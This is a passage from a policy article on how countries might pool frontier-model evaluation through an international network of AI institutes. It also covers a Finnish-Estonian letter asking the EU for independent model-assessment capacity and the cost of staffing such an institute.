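Most countries have no frontier developer and little chance of hiring 40 people who can test a frontier model. They can pool their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Japan, South Korea, the EU, Britain and the United States, according to Christoph. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten member institutes in the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

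Kenya's role grew from labelling data to designing tasks. For the 2025 exercise on agents, led by Singapore and the UK, its researchers also translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Such work is useful to everyone, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language without a British tester noticing. But when Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, they found that those that designed a test without controlling the resources to run it never gained more than partial independence.

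A fairer arrangement would let one well-protected institute host a model while others send the host tests and receive full records of the runs. The others would also need the right to repeat tests and publish their conclusions, or they would have to trust the host much as governments now trust developers. Sharing tests would save a lot of work, because if ten institutes each spent five months building a cyber range, each could use all ten. However, leaks would become more likely because more people would know the tests, and developers would have to agree to let the host run their models for foreign governments.

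In November, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, joined leaders from more than 30 countries and the Commission in signing a call for stronger international cooperation on controlling frontier models (ERR News' *Estonian PM*). Signing such a call is much easier than lending staff to an institute or giving it access to a model.

### The Finnish and Estonian letter

Shortly before EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Finland and Estonia argued in a letter obtained by Politico that Europe needs an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models and their risks, according to Calea Europeană. They also wanted EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents, and investment in European frontier models.

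The AI Office could provide this capacity if it grew, or the EU could create a separate institute. A separate institute could be more independent of the Commission's trade and industrial policy, but it would compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists. Independence would matter even more if the EU followed the letter's other advice and paid for a European frontier model, because the EU would then be funding both the model and its evaluators.

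The leaders took no publicly reported decision on the proposal. At the informal meeting, they heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

Cost is a poor reason to delay hiring. If each post cost 150,000 euros a year, Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff would mean spending 24 million euros a year, less than a thousandth of what the EU hopes to raise for its seven largest computing centres. Recruiting and keeping 120 more qualified people will be harder than funding them.
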